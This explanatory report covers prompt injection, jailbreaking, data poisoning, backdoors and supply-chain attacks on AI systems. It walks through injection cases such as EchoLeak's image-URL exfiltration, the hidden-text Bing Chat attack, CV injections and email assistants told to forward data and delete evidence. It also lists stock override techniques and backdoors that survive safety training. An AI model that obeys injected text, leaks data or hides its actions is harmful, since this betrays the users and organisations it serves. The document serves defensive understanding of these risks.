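# Prompt injection, model manipulation and supply-chain compromise: cyber threats to AI systems

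## What are these three threats, and where do they strike an AI system?

Prompt injection, model manipulation and supply-chain compromise are ways of attacking an organisation through the AI systems it uses. Most of these systems are built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers use LLMs to build chatbots and agents, which are AI systems that produce text and also act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Model manipulation changes a model's behaviour by altering its training data, its learned parameters or the documents it relies on. Supply-chain compromise reaches the organisation through something it gets from others, such as a model, a dataset, a software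 package or a tool.

Government institutes have catalogued these attacks, but they classify them differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal and access. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists 12 types of attack, grouped by whether they target training, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Most attacks on outputs, such as copying a model by sending it huge numbers of questions, are not among the three threats.

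### One assistant, from training data to a request

Suppose a company wants an assistant for its staff that answers questions from internal documents, reads incoming email and drafts replies. The company will almost certainly not train a model from scratch. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and develop the application. People the company has never dealt with will therefore have decided much of how its assistant works.

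The chain starts with a model developer that gathers text, much of it from the public web. There is too much for anyone to read in full. One estimate puts the efficient amount of training text for a model with 520 billion parameters at 11 trillion tokens. An attacker who gets text into the collection can attempt data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. This does not always require a break-in. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

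Training turns the text into weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. After a first round on raw text, developers fine-tune the model on smaller sets of example answers and human ratings to make it useful and curb harmful output. Those smaller sets are vulnerable too, because developers often collect them from many people. AISI Japan adds that an attacker can modify the training program itself so that the model memorises too much of its training data and later leaks it.

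The developer then either publishes the model's weights, often on a model registry (a site, such as Hugging Face, from which users download models), or keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Anyone can alter published weights and offer the altered copy to others, while outsiders can only query a hosted model and, with some providers, fine-tune it. A company that downloads a model faces two separate dangers. The weights may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. The file may also contain ordinary program code that runs when the company's software loads the model, regardless of what the model has learned.

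Next, the company's developers build the application. They write a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what the assistant is for. They also connect the model to a store of internal documents. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the store and gives the model the matching passages, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The developers then add tools for mail and calendars, and connect the parts with software packages written elsewhere. An attacker can enter through any part that comes from a supplier, or plant a misleading document in the store, an attack that AISI Japan added to its list in 2026 as "knowledge poisoning". Planting a document counts as model manipulation because it changes the model's answers, even though the weights stay the same.

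Finally, an employee makes a request. The model receives the developer's instructions, the request, the retrieved passages and the results from tools as a single text, its context. Prompt injection strikes here, through text that an attacker has placed in the context. The software developer Simon Willison usually illustrates this with an imaginary email assistant named Marvin. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) describes an outsider sending Marvin's owner an email that tells Marvin to search the mailbox for "password reset", forward whatever it finds to the attacker, and then delete the evidence. The owner need only ask for help with the mail to expose Marvin to these instructions. Because instructions and data share one channel, nothing guarantees that the model will summarise the email rather than obey it.

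### What the attacker changes, and what access that takes

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four things an attacker may control: the training data, the queries, the resources that the system will read, and the model. The table matches these to the attacks on the company's assistant and adds attacks that come through a supplier.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs |
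|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The message typed to the assistant | Permission to use it, as any customer or employee has |
| Indirect prompt injection | A web page, email, file or tool result that the system reads while working | Control of that one item, and none over the AI system |
| Data poisoning | Training examples | Control of a part of the training data |
| Tampering with weights | The learned numbers | The weights themselves, or a fine-tuning service |
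| Poisoning reference documents | What the assistant looks up | A way to get text into the document store |
| Supply-chain compromise | A model, dataset, package or tool before it reaches the company | A place among the suppliers, or control of one |

Indirect prompt injection is the easiest of these attacks to attempt, since someone who can email the company can try it immediately. An attacker who poisons training data has to act before the training run, and benefits only if somebody then uses the model for something worth attacking. The most demanding attacks on AISI Japan's list require access to a machine's physical memory, which few outsiders will ever have.

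The last row, supply-chain compromise, differs from the others because it is named for the attacker's route into the system, while prompt injection and model manipulation are named for what the attacker does to it. A poisoned dataset bought from a vendor is therefore both model manipulation and supply-chain compromise, and there is usually little point in arguing over which heading it belongs under.

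### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for an attack that others had already found. He named it after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to a database. Both attacks are possible because an application joins trusted instructions to untrusted input. In Willison's simplest case, a developer builds a translation app by writing "Translate the following into French" and appending whatever the user types. A user who types an instruction to forget that and recite a poem like a pirate may well get the poem instead of a translation. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, Willison (2025) insists that the attack targets the application, not the model underneath it.

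Many people who heard the term "prompt injection" assumed it meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. That is closer to jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to break its own rules. Willison (2024) published a post to distinguish the two terms.

*SoK* (2026), a study that classifies prompt injection attacks, distinguishes them from jailbreaks. It defines a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and its goal, which is to obtain content the model was trained to refuse. It defines an injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. If there is no such instruction to override, the attack is not an injection, however it is worded. An attack can therefore be one without being the other. Making a customer-service bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's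 rules and no safety training forbids it. The "grandma" exploit, in which a user asks the model to play a grandmother who recites forbidden instructions, is a jailbreak, but it is not an injection if the model has no system prompt, because there are no instructions to override.

The two also differ in who attacks whom. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) says the jailbreaker is typically the user, and *Beware EviLLM* (2026) notes that in many jailbreaks it is unclear who the victim is. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user. For a company that uses an assistant, the practical difference is that an employee who jailbreaks it is misusing a company tool, while an employee whose assistant obeys a stranger's email has done nothing wrong.

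Testers need different methods for each. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) records how a system responds to a plainly hazardous request, then disguises the same request and checks whether the system behaves worse. That procedure would miss most of what matters about injection, because the injected request often looks harmless. For example, an email assistant is supposed to forward emails. A request to forward one is an attack only because of where it came from, and a model trained to refuse dangerous content has no particular reason to refuse it.

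Attackers can still use injection and jailbreaking together. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive steps. Injection gets the attacker's text into the context, and jailbreaking then loosens the limits on what the model will do. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) likewise finds that the two often compound in practice.

### Attacks on AI systems and attacks made with AI

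Public discussion of "AI cyber threats" also covers a different subject, criminals and states using AI to attack ordinary targets. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of this. It cites security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools to assist their operations. A hospital that receives a phishing email written by a chatbot has been attacked with AI, whether or not it owns any AI system.

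Jailbreaking can be both an attack on an AI system and a way to use that system against someone else. For example, a criminal might bypass a chatbot's restrictions to get help with malware. Injections that spread also fit both descriptions. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that instructs an email assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so each hijacked assistant is used to attack the next. AISI Japan leaves out conventional hacking such as the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device, because the thief has not interfered with the model's training, operation, inputs or outputs. Companies still need ordinary security measures to protect their models from such theft.

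### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm by three properties that an attacker can damage, and the scheme carries over to AI.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions that made a chatbot coax the user into giving their name and then send it to the attacker through a web address. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intends. An attacker who poisons a coding assistant's training data can make it suggest insecure code, and a programmer who accepts the suggestion may not notice the problem. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it. A short injected instruction can tell the model to finish a long, looping task before it answers, or not to use its search tool.

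A single successful attack can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. AISI Japan classifies "system compromise", where an attacker takes control of the wider computer system, under integrity, but warns that it makes conventional attacks of every kind possible. Jailbreaks fit the scheme badly, since a model that gives out forbidden advice may have leaked nothing private and may be running normally. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal for such cases, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used.

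### How the threats join in one attack

If the company downloads a model instead of renting one, the supplier, or someone posing as a supplier, may have manipulated the weights to add a backdoor. Fine-tuning the model on company data may not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted after downstream users fine-tuned a model, and others in which they persisted through additional safety training. The backdoor's trigger can be a single word that switches off the model's refusals.

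A third-party tool can carry a prompt injection in its description. Many tools now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software and data. Each tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use it. Whoever supplies the tool can put instructions in that text. *SoK* ranks the sources of text in a system by trust, and gives the developer's own prompt high trust and the user's message medium trust. It gives MCP tool descriptions no trust, the same as web pages, uploaded files and retrieved documents. Most developers would think of a tool's description as part of the program, and would therefore trust it far too much.

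An attacker can plant a page in the document store that corrupts the assistant's answers, such as one with a false refund policy, or one that carries an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction to email the customer list somewhere. Both attacks require the same access, and a single document could contain both.

### The ladder of evidence

The evidence for claims about these threats varies widely in strength, and treating it all alike causes much confusion. It can be sorted into four levels, from weakest to strongest: a laboratory result, a flaw shown in a shipped product, a payload found in the wild, and a confirmed victim.

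Most of the literature reports laboratory results, which show that an attack works on a system that researchers set up or chose. For its second edition, AISI Japan added 64 papers from four large security conferences, so its list is a good guide to which attacks are possible but doesn't indicate how common they are.

A flaw in a shipped product is stronger evidence, because real customers were exposed to it. Willison lists 14 products and features, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Slack and Amazon Q, in which people reported the same flaw between April 2023 and February 2025. Injected text tells the assistant to display an image whose web address contains private data, and when the image loads, the data goes to the attacker's server. The security company Invariant Labs posted a test message in a public GitHub repository. An assistant connected through GitHub's official MCP server read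 the message and published details of the user's private repositories. Such demonstrations are still proofs of concept, which show that an attack is possible but not that it has harmed anyone. When Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions", they could be referring only to demonstrations like these and not to any stronger kind of evidence.

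A payload is the part of an attack that carries the harmful instruction or code. A payload found "in the wild" is one discovered in real use, outside a researcher's own test. One example is a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents. Finding such a page shows that somebody tried an attack, but it doesn't show whether any agent read the page or obeyed the instructions.

A confirmed victim is an identifiable person or organisation that lost data, money or service, with evidence that the attack was the cause. This standard is demanding, and a lack of confirmed victims is hard to interpret because some of these attacks remove their own traces. The email to Marvin contains instructions for the assistant to delete the forwarded messages and then the email itself, so the mailbox's owner would have very little evidence to report.

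## How does adopting AI systems change an organisation's cyber risk?

An organisation that adopts an AI system takes on new cyber risk in four ways. Text from outsiders can trigger actions that only staff could take before. Outsiders can misuse the system's permissions. The organisation has to trust new suppliers and components. Staff start to use AI tools that nobody has approved. However, much of the added risk comes from ordinary bugs, because an AI system is also software.

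### From a stranger's email to a privileged action

In a company without an AI assistant, a hostile email does harm if an employee believes it or if it carries a file that exploits a software bug. If the company uses an assistant that has permission to act, the attacker no longer needs to fool a person or find a bug.

The harm a prompt injection can cause depends on the tools the AI system can use. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. If the model can only return a score, the worst outcome is an undeserved interview. If it can also open other candidates' files and send email, the hidden text could make it send those files to a stranger. David C tells developers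 to assume that a successful injection can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together create a risk of data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An assistant that can search internal documents, read incoming email and send replies has all three. A company can easily combine them by accident. For example, one team might approve an assistant that only searches documents, and another might connect it to the mailbox a few months later, with neither team having an obvious reason to object to its own step.

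### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive debugging output.

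University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain the problem. The compiler had permission to write to a billing file because it recorded each customer's usage there. Customers had no such permission, but a customer could name the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler would then overwrite the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write to the file, not the customer's.

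Like the compiler, an email assistant can be made to misuse its permissions. It acts with its owner's permissions, but an outsider's email can determine how it uses them. If a hijacked assistant forwards a message, ordinary access controls won't block this, because a valid account is sending a permitted email. The forwarded message will also look like routine activity in the logs.

Programmers can fix the compiler by making it open the debugging file with the customer's permissions and the billing file with its own. David C argues that nobody can fix an LLM this way, because it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Organisations can still reduce the risk, for example by limiting an agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. He suggests that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system where the remaining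 risk is unacceptable.

AI products can also contain confused deputies of the older kind, which can be repaired. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to models from different providers. It holds the keys to the company's accounts with those providers. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* describes a flaw that let a user of the gateway redirect a request, along with the company's key, to a server of their choice. The attack did not depend on tricking a model, and LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw with an update.

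### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented figures. Suppose the company's assistant reads 10,000 hostile emails a year and 0.5% of them hijack it. Suppose also that it has an outbound channel, meaning some way to send data out, in 10% of its sessions. The expected number of leaks is the product of the three figures:

10,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 5

The emails produce 50 hijacks a year, and five of those leak data. The table changes one figure at a time.

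| Change | Hostile items read | Hijack rate | Sessions with an outbound channel | Hijacks | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Assistant reads mail from known senders only | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Assistant also reads web pages | 30,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 150 | 15 |
| Model resists injection ten times better | 10,000 | 0.05% | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
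| Every session can send data out | 10,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| No session can send data out | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 50 | 0 |

Cutting any of the three figures tenfold also cuts the leaks tenfold, but the company doesn't have equal control over all three. The company decides what the assistant may read and whether it can send anything. The hijack rate depends on the model and on how hard attackers try, and an attacker who learns that one email in 200 works can send more. Closing every outbound channel stops the leaks, but it leaves 50 hijacks in which the assistant might delete files or give its owner a false summary.

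Permissions also determine how much each leak can expose. If the assistant can search a mailbox of 20,000 messages, five leaks could expose as many as 100,000 messages. If it can open only the conversation it is working on, with perhaps ten messages, five leaks would expose about 50.

If each email's chance of success is independent of the others, the starting case gives a 99.3% chance of at least one leak in a year. Cutting the hijack rate to 0.05% lowers the average to half a leak a year, but the chance of at least one is still 39%. Getting that chance below 5% would take a hijack rate of about 0.005%, a hundredth of the original. In practice the emails are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it. Leaks would then come in bursts, and a year without leaks would be poor evidence that the assistant is safe.

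### New suppliers and components

The company also has to trust the suppliers of the model, gateway, document store and connecting tools, and often those suppliers' own suppliers. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by a UK innovation company and an Oxford University research centre, points out that the buyer of a ready-made AI service may not know how the supplier built the model, what data it relies on or how the supplier updates it.

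The white paper draws on a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations. About 14 of them (78%) reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, and about five (28%) reported a change of vendor over trust or compliance problems. The sample was small and all the respondents were about to attend a workshop on the subject, so the figures illustrate the problem but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

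TechRadar reports that many AI platforms and internal tools have the LiteLLM gateway built in, so a company may be running it without having chosen it or knowing it is there. TechRadar also reports more than 90 million downloads a month. This suggests wide use, but it doesn't show how many organisations use LiteLLM, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

The gateway in turn depends on other software. Microsoft (2026) investigated a compromised LiteLLM gateway and concluded that the attackers had probably entered through its exposed interface. The evidence fits an attack that combined two flaws. A flaw in Starlette, a general-purpose component for building web services, could let an attacker get past the login, and a flaw in LiteLLM itself let a logged-in user run commands on the machine. A company that had reviewed only the components it considered AI might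 not have checked Starlette.

### Tools that nobody approved

Staff can adopt AI without any decision by the organisation, a practice often called "shadow AI". An employee might paste a customer list into a chatbot through a personal account, install a browser extension that summarises web pages, or connect an agent to the work mailbox by clicking "allow".

The pasted list is a confidentiality problem even without an attacker, because the data has gone to a supplier with which the company may have no contract. The agent is more dangerous because it has the employee's permissions, reads text from strangers and brings in its own suppliers. The security team can't restrict or update a tool it doesn't know about, and it may have no logs to examine after an incident. In the worked example, the 10,000 would exclude hostile mail read by unapproved assistants, so the estimate of five leaks would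 be too low by an unknown amount.

Software developers can create a particularly large exposure this way. A developer can install an AI coding tool or MCP server in minutes. As eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes, these tools and servers can hold credentials, access to source code and permissions over the systems that build and release software.

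A ban on AI tools may increase the risk from unapproved use if the company offers no alternative, because staff who find the tools useful then have a reason to hide them. An approved assistant with limited permissions can therefore reduce that risk, even though it adds to others.

### Much of the added risk is ordinary software risk

Some of the firmest evidence of attacks on AI systems comes from attacks that do not manipulate a model. On 8 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an SQL injection. LiteLLM checked a caller's key by pasting it into the text of a database query. An attacker without an account could send a key written to alter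 the query, then read the database and gain access to the credentials that LiteLLM managed.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and CISA set a three-day deadline for fixing it. David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults, but this case was in one of the most popular new AI components. Unlike prompt injection, the flaw had a complete fix, which users could install by updating to version 1.83.7.

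Langflow, a tool for building agents and other AI applications, has had a run of such flaws:

- In May 2025 CISA listed one that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it, as NIST's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail* records.
- In May 2026 it listed another. NIST's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail* explains that a malicious web page could take over the session of a logged-in user who visited it, and then run code.
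- In August 2026 CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned of a third, which again let an attacker run code without logging in.

Another LiteLLM flaw was among seven that CISA added on 2 September 2026. According to eSecurity Planet, an attacker could use a made-up access token to open a session with the gateway's MCP service and potentially reach the tools connected to it. That could give the attacker much the same power as a successful prompt injection, without having to manipulate a model.

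A CISA listing is evidence that somebody exploited a flaw, but it doesn't identify or count the victims. Microsoft's investigation gives more detail, although it describes the three victims only by the software they ran, and Microsoft sells security products. On the LiteLLM gateway, attackers collected model providers' keys, copied database records and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. They altered RAGFlow, a program for retrieval-augmented generation, to send them each new provider key a user entered. In Kestra, which runs automated workflows, they created a workflow to read settings from neighbouring programs, and they installed mining software. The break-ins were conventional, and AI made these systems attractive mainly because each had so many credentials or so much computing power in one place.

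### Counting the vulnerabilities

The security company Trend Micro, under its TrendAI brand, has tried to count such flaws. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 public vulnerability records and classed 6,086 of those disclosed between 2018 and 2025 as affecting AI systems. Of these, 2,130 were disclosed in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024, while vulnerability disclosures of all kinds grew by 17.9%.

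| Category | AI-related vulnerabilities, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU drivers and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% |
| Agents | 363 | 6.0% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% |

The table leaves out three of the eight categories: model security (876), data pipelines (755) and the AI supply chain (114). The categories overlap, and the eight counts add up to 8,204. About half of the vulnerabilities concern GPUs (the processors that train and run most models) and the software that operates them. A company that rents access to a hosted model doesn't run this hardware, so its supplier has to deal with most of these flaws. Many graphics drivers also run on computers that aren't used for AI.

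The types of flaw are familiar too. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser, is the most common, with 62 of the 664 AI-related records that specify a type. Code injection is second with 45, and every other type in the top ten also predates LLMs. This supports the view that AI software mostly has ordinary bugs, but the records probably understate prompt injection, because they are best suited to flaws in particular versions of a program, which an update can remove.

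The growth figures also need caution, partly because Trend Micro sells protection against these threats. The count rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's audit of its machine-learning framework, TensorFlow. When more people look for flaws, the count rises even if the software has not become less safe. An LLM also did part of the sorting and apparently made some mistakes. The figures imply that seven MCP flaws date from before 2024, but Anthropic released MCP only in November 2024.

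### The case that adoption lowers risk

AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws. Defenders have the source code of their own products and can correct it before release, while outsiders often have to work from the finished program. The bugs in AI software are often simple errors that automated review should be good at catching. Check Point Research, the security team that found the key-stealing flaw in LiteLLM, said that this flaw and a second one belonged to a "well understood class" of errors.

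An assistant may also be less risky than the process it replaces. Employees fall for hostile email too, which the worked example leaves out. If the assistant filters out messages that would have deceived an employee, the company should weigh the losses this prevents against the five leaks.

The main objection is that attackers can use the same models. Microsoft noticed that several of the attackers' programs were unusually tidy, with explanatory comments and careful error handling. This is common in AI-generated code, but Microsoft drew no conclusion about who or what had written the programs. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the fix. CISA listed the second Langflow flaw more than five months after its publication, which suggests that attackers were still finding unpatched copies. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws but not their repair, it could help attackers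 more than defenders.

None of the work described here measures the net effect of adopting AI on an organisation's cyber risk. Measuring it would require comparing similar organisations with and without AI, or the same organisations before and after adoption, and including the attacks that AI prevented. Vulnerability counts are a poor substitute because they can rise when security improves. When a defender uses AI to find a flaw in an AI product and reports it, TrendAI's total goes up by one, even though everyone who installs the fix is safer.

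## How does prompt injection work, and why is it hard to prevent?

Prompt injection exploits the way a language model processes its context, so it doesn't require a mistake in anyone's code. Developers can close individual routes of attack, but no software update removes the problem, because the model still processes its context the same way.

### One email, step by step

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Aim Security discovered the flaw, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure.

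The attacker starts by sending an employee an email with no attachment, so ordinary filters have little to catch. The attacker asks for confidential project material, wording the request as if it were meant for the human recipient. This phrasing got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier.

Nothing more happens until the employee asks Copilot a question, perhaps about the progress of a project. Copilot's software searches the employee's mailbox and files and adds the matching passages to the context along with the question. One of those passages is the attacker's email, which is now in the same context as Microsoft's instructions and the company's internal documents.

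The model then writes an answer, treating part of the stranger's text as an instruction. It puts sensitive details from the context into the web address of an image, which it includes in the answer. The email also contains an instruction not to mention it, so nothing in the answer shows where the image came from.

Copilot could not send email on its own, but the program that displayed its answers loaded images automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. Two safeguards should have prevented this. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but an approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address on request. That service was a confused deputy of the older, repairable kind. The employee did not click anything and saw, at most, a broken image.

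Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before it became public in June. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip such links and images from incoming content, and an option to keep outside email away from Copilot. These changes block the attack's route outside the model, but they don't enable the model to distinguish a colleague's request from a stranger's.

EchoLeak was demonstrated in a shipped product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which an injected email made the assistant collect inbox data and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, where the agent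 itself visited the attacker's address. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no known campaign against users.

### From typed commands to planted ones

In the first demonstrations of prompt injection, in 2022, the attacker was the user. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro showed that year that a user could divert a model from its task or make it reveal its hidden instructions. The harm was usually small because most of these users were attacking their own sessions.

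Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that the attacker can be someone other than the user. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They put instructions in parts of a page that the browser did not display. In one test, the hidden text instructed the assistant to get the user's name but did not specify what to say. The assistant made small talk about the user's work, learned that he was a journalist, and later offered him a link with his name encoded in it.

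Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted the same text from a web page. Its designers, like most people at the time, had apparently assumed that hostile input would come through the chat box.

Greshake and colleagues also built a mock assistant with email, an address book and a memory, and made it forward an injection to the user's contacts. The demonstration used only prepared messages, so it was a laboratory result. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but became much weaker inside larger programs.

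### The formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, turned these demonstrations into a definition. An application gives a model *f* an instruction *s* followed by some data *x*, and the model returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. Together, *s* and *x* form the target task, which is what the user wants done. The attacker has a different task in mind, the injected task, with its own instruction *s′* and data *x′*. The attacker can change neither the model nor *s*, but can replace *x* with a compromised version built from all three pieces of text:

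x̃ = A(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)

*A* is the attacker's method of combining them. The model now returns *f*(*s* ⊕ x̃), and the attack succeeds if this output accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

The paper's example resembles David C's recruiter example. The target task is to say whether a CV shows three years' experience with a certain programming tool. The applicant changes only the data, by adding an instruction to answer yes.

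With this definition, researchers can count successful attacks by checking which task the model performed. But the word "instead" is too strict, because a model can perform both tasks. In EchoLeak, Copilot answered the employee's question and leaked data in the same reply. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) examines injections that stay close to the user's task, such as one that leaves most of a summary intact but changes a single material fact. Users, and tests that check only for an obvious switch of task, could miss these injections.

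### Why the model has no dependable boundary

Model providers try to separate instructions from data by wrapping each piece of text in role tags, which label it as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the output of a tool or the model's own reasoning. They then train the model to give some roles more authority than others. A web page arrives as tool output, so the model should use it as information but never follow instructions in it.

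A model can fail to separate instructions from data even when nobody is attacking it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set up a small model as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it for a summary. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked for a reply to confirm receipt, and the model sent one.

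To measure the problem, Zverev and colleagues placed a harmless question, such as what to call a group of crows, either in the instructions or in the data. If the answer contained the word "murder", the model had carried out the question instead of processing it as text. Their separation score is:

separation = questions answered as instructions but not as data ÷ questions answered as instructions

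A model that never confused instructions with data would score 100%. Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and within a family the larger or newer model tended to score lower. These models are now old, and the test was somewhat harsh because its "data" was the user's message, which developers train chatbots to answer. GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3% with a prompt that marked the data clearly, though GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had also written much of the test.

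More recent work suggests that the marking fails because a text's style can override its role tag inside the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity while the model read identical passages in different role tags, so the classifier could learn only the tags' effect. They then put text in the style of the model's own reasoning inside user tags. The classifier assigned an 85% probability on average to the text being the model's reasoning, and 2% to it being the user's.

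This matters because attackers can choose the style of their text, even though the provider controls the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. That is only a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also changed the style directly. When they fed models false reasoning that justified a forbidden request, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they reworded the reasoning to make the same argument without sounding like the model, the rate fell to 10%.

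### Where the SQL comparison misleads

The standard fix for an SQL injection flaw like LiteLLM's is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the value separately. If the value looks like a command, the database still won't run it, because it only stores values or compares them.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a database distinguishes the two, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token. A developer can write in the prompt that everything between two markers is data, but the model processes that instruction together with the rest of the text, which can override it.

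David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads many security professionals to expect a similar fix. A developer who thinks of SQL may try to clean the input, such as by blocking messages that contain "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can phrase the same demand in endless other ways. Researchers have tried to detect injections, to train models to favour genuine instructions, and to highlight the data in a prompt. In his view, these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

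### How attackers write and hide the instruction

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on prompt injection attacks. In 23, the researchers wrote the injection by hand or followed rules of thumb, and in the other 14 they used automated search to optimise it.

The handwritten methods are simple. Liu and colleagues list four: adding the instruction to the end of the data, putting special characters before the instruction so that it looks like a new section, telling the model to ignore what came before, and supplying a fake answer so that the original task appears finished. Their attack combining all four worked better than any one alone.

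If the attacker has the model's weights, a program can calculate how each token affects the chance of the desired response, swap tokens to raise that chance, and repeat. The resulting text may look like gibberish. Without the weights, a program can try many variants, keep those that work best, and alter them again. Of the 37 papers, 28 assume no access to the model's internals, which is the usual position of an outsider attacking a commercial assistant. However, these counts describe what researchers study, and criminals may find the simple methods sufficient.

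Attackers can often hide the instruction from people easily, because the model can receive content that the user doesn't notice. An assistant's software usually extracts all the text from a page or file and discards the formatting. A recruiter who opens a CV can't see white text on a white background, but the model processes it like any other text. Attackers can also put instructions inside images when the model accepts them, and Greshake and colleagues built an early example. Wang and colleagues count 27 papers in which the attack is hidden, whether in images, unusual encodings, optimised strings or a mass of other material. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to hide the instruction, because an employee who relies on an assistant may never open the email that contains it.

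### Injections that outlast the session

An ordinary injection loses its effect when the session ends and the application clears the context. Many assistants now have a memory, which is a set of notes that they keep from one session to the next. In memory poisoning, an injection makes the assistant save a note of the attacker's choosing, which the assistant retrieves in later sessions.

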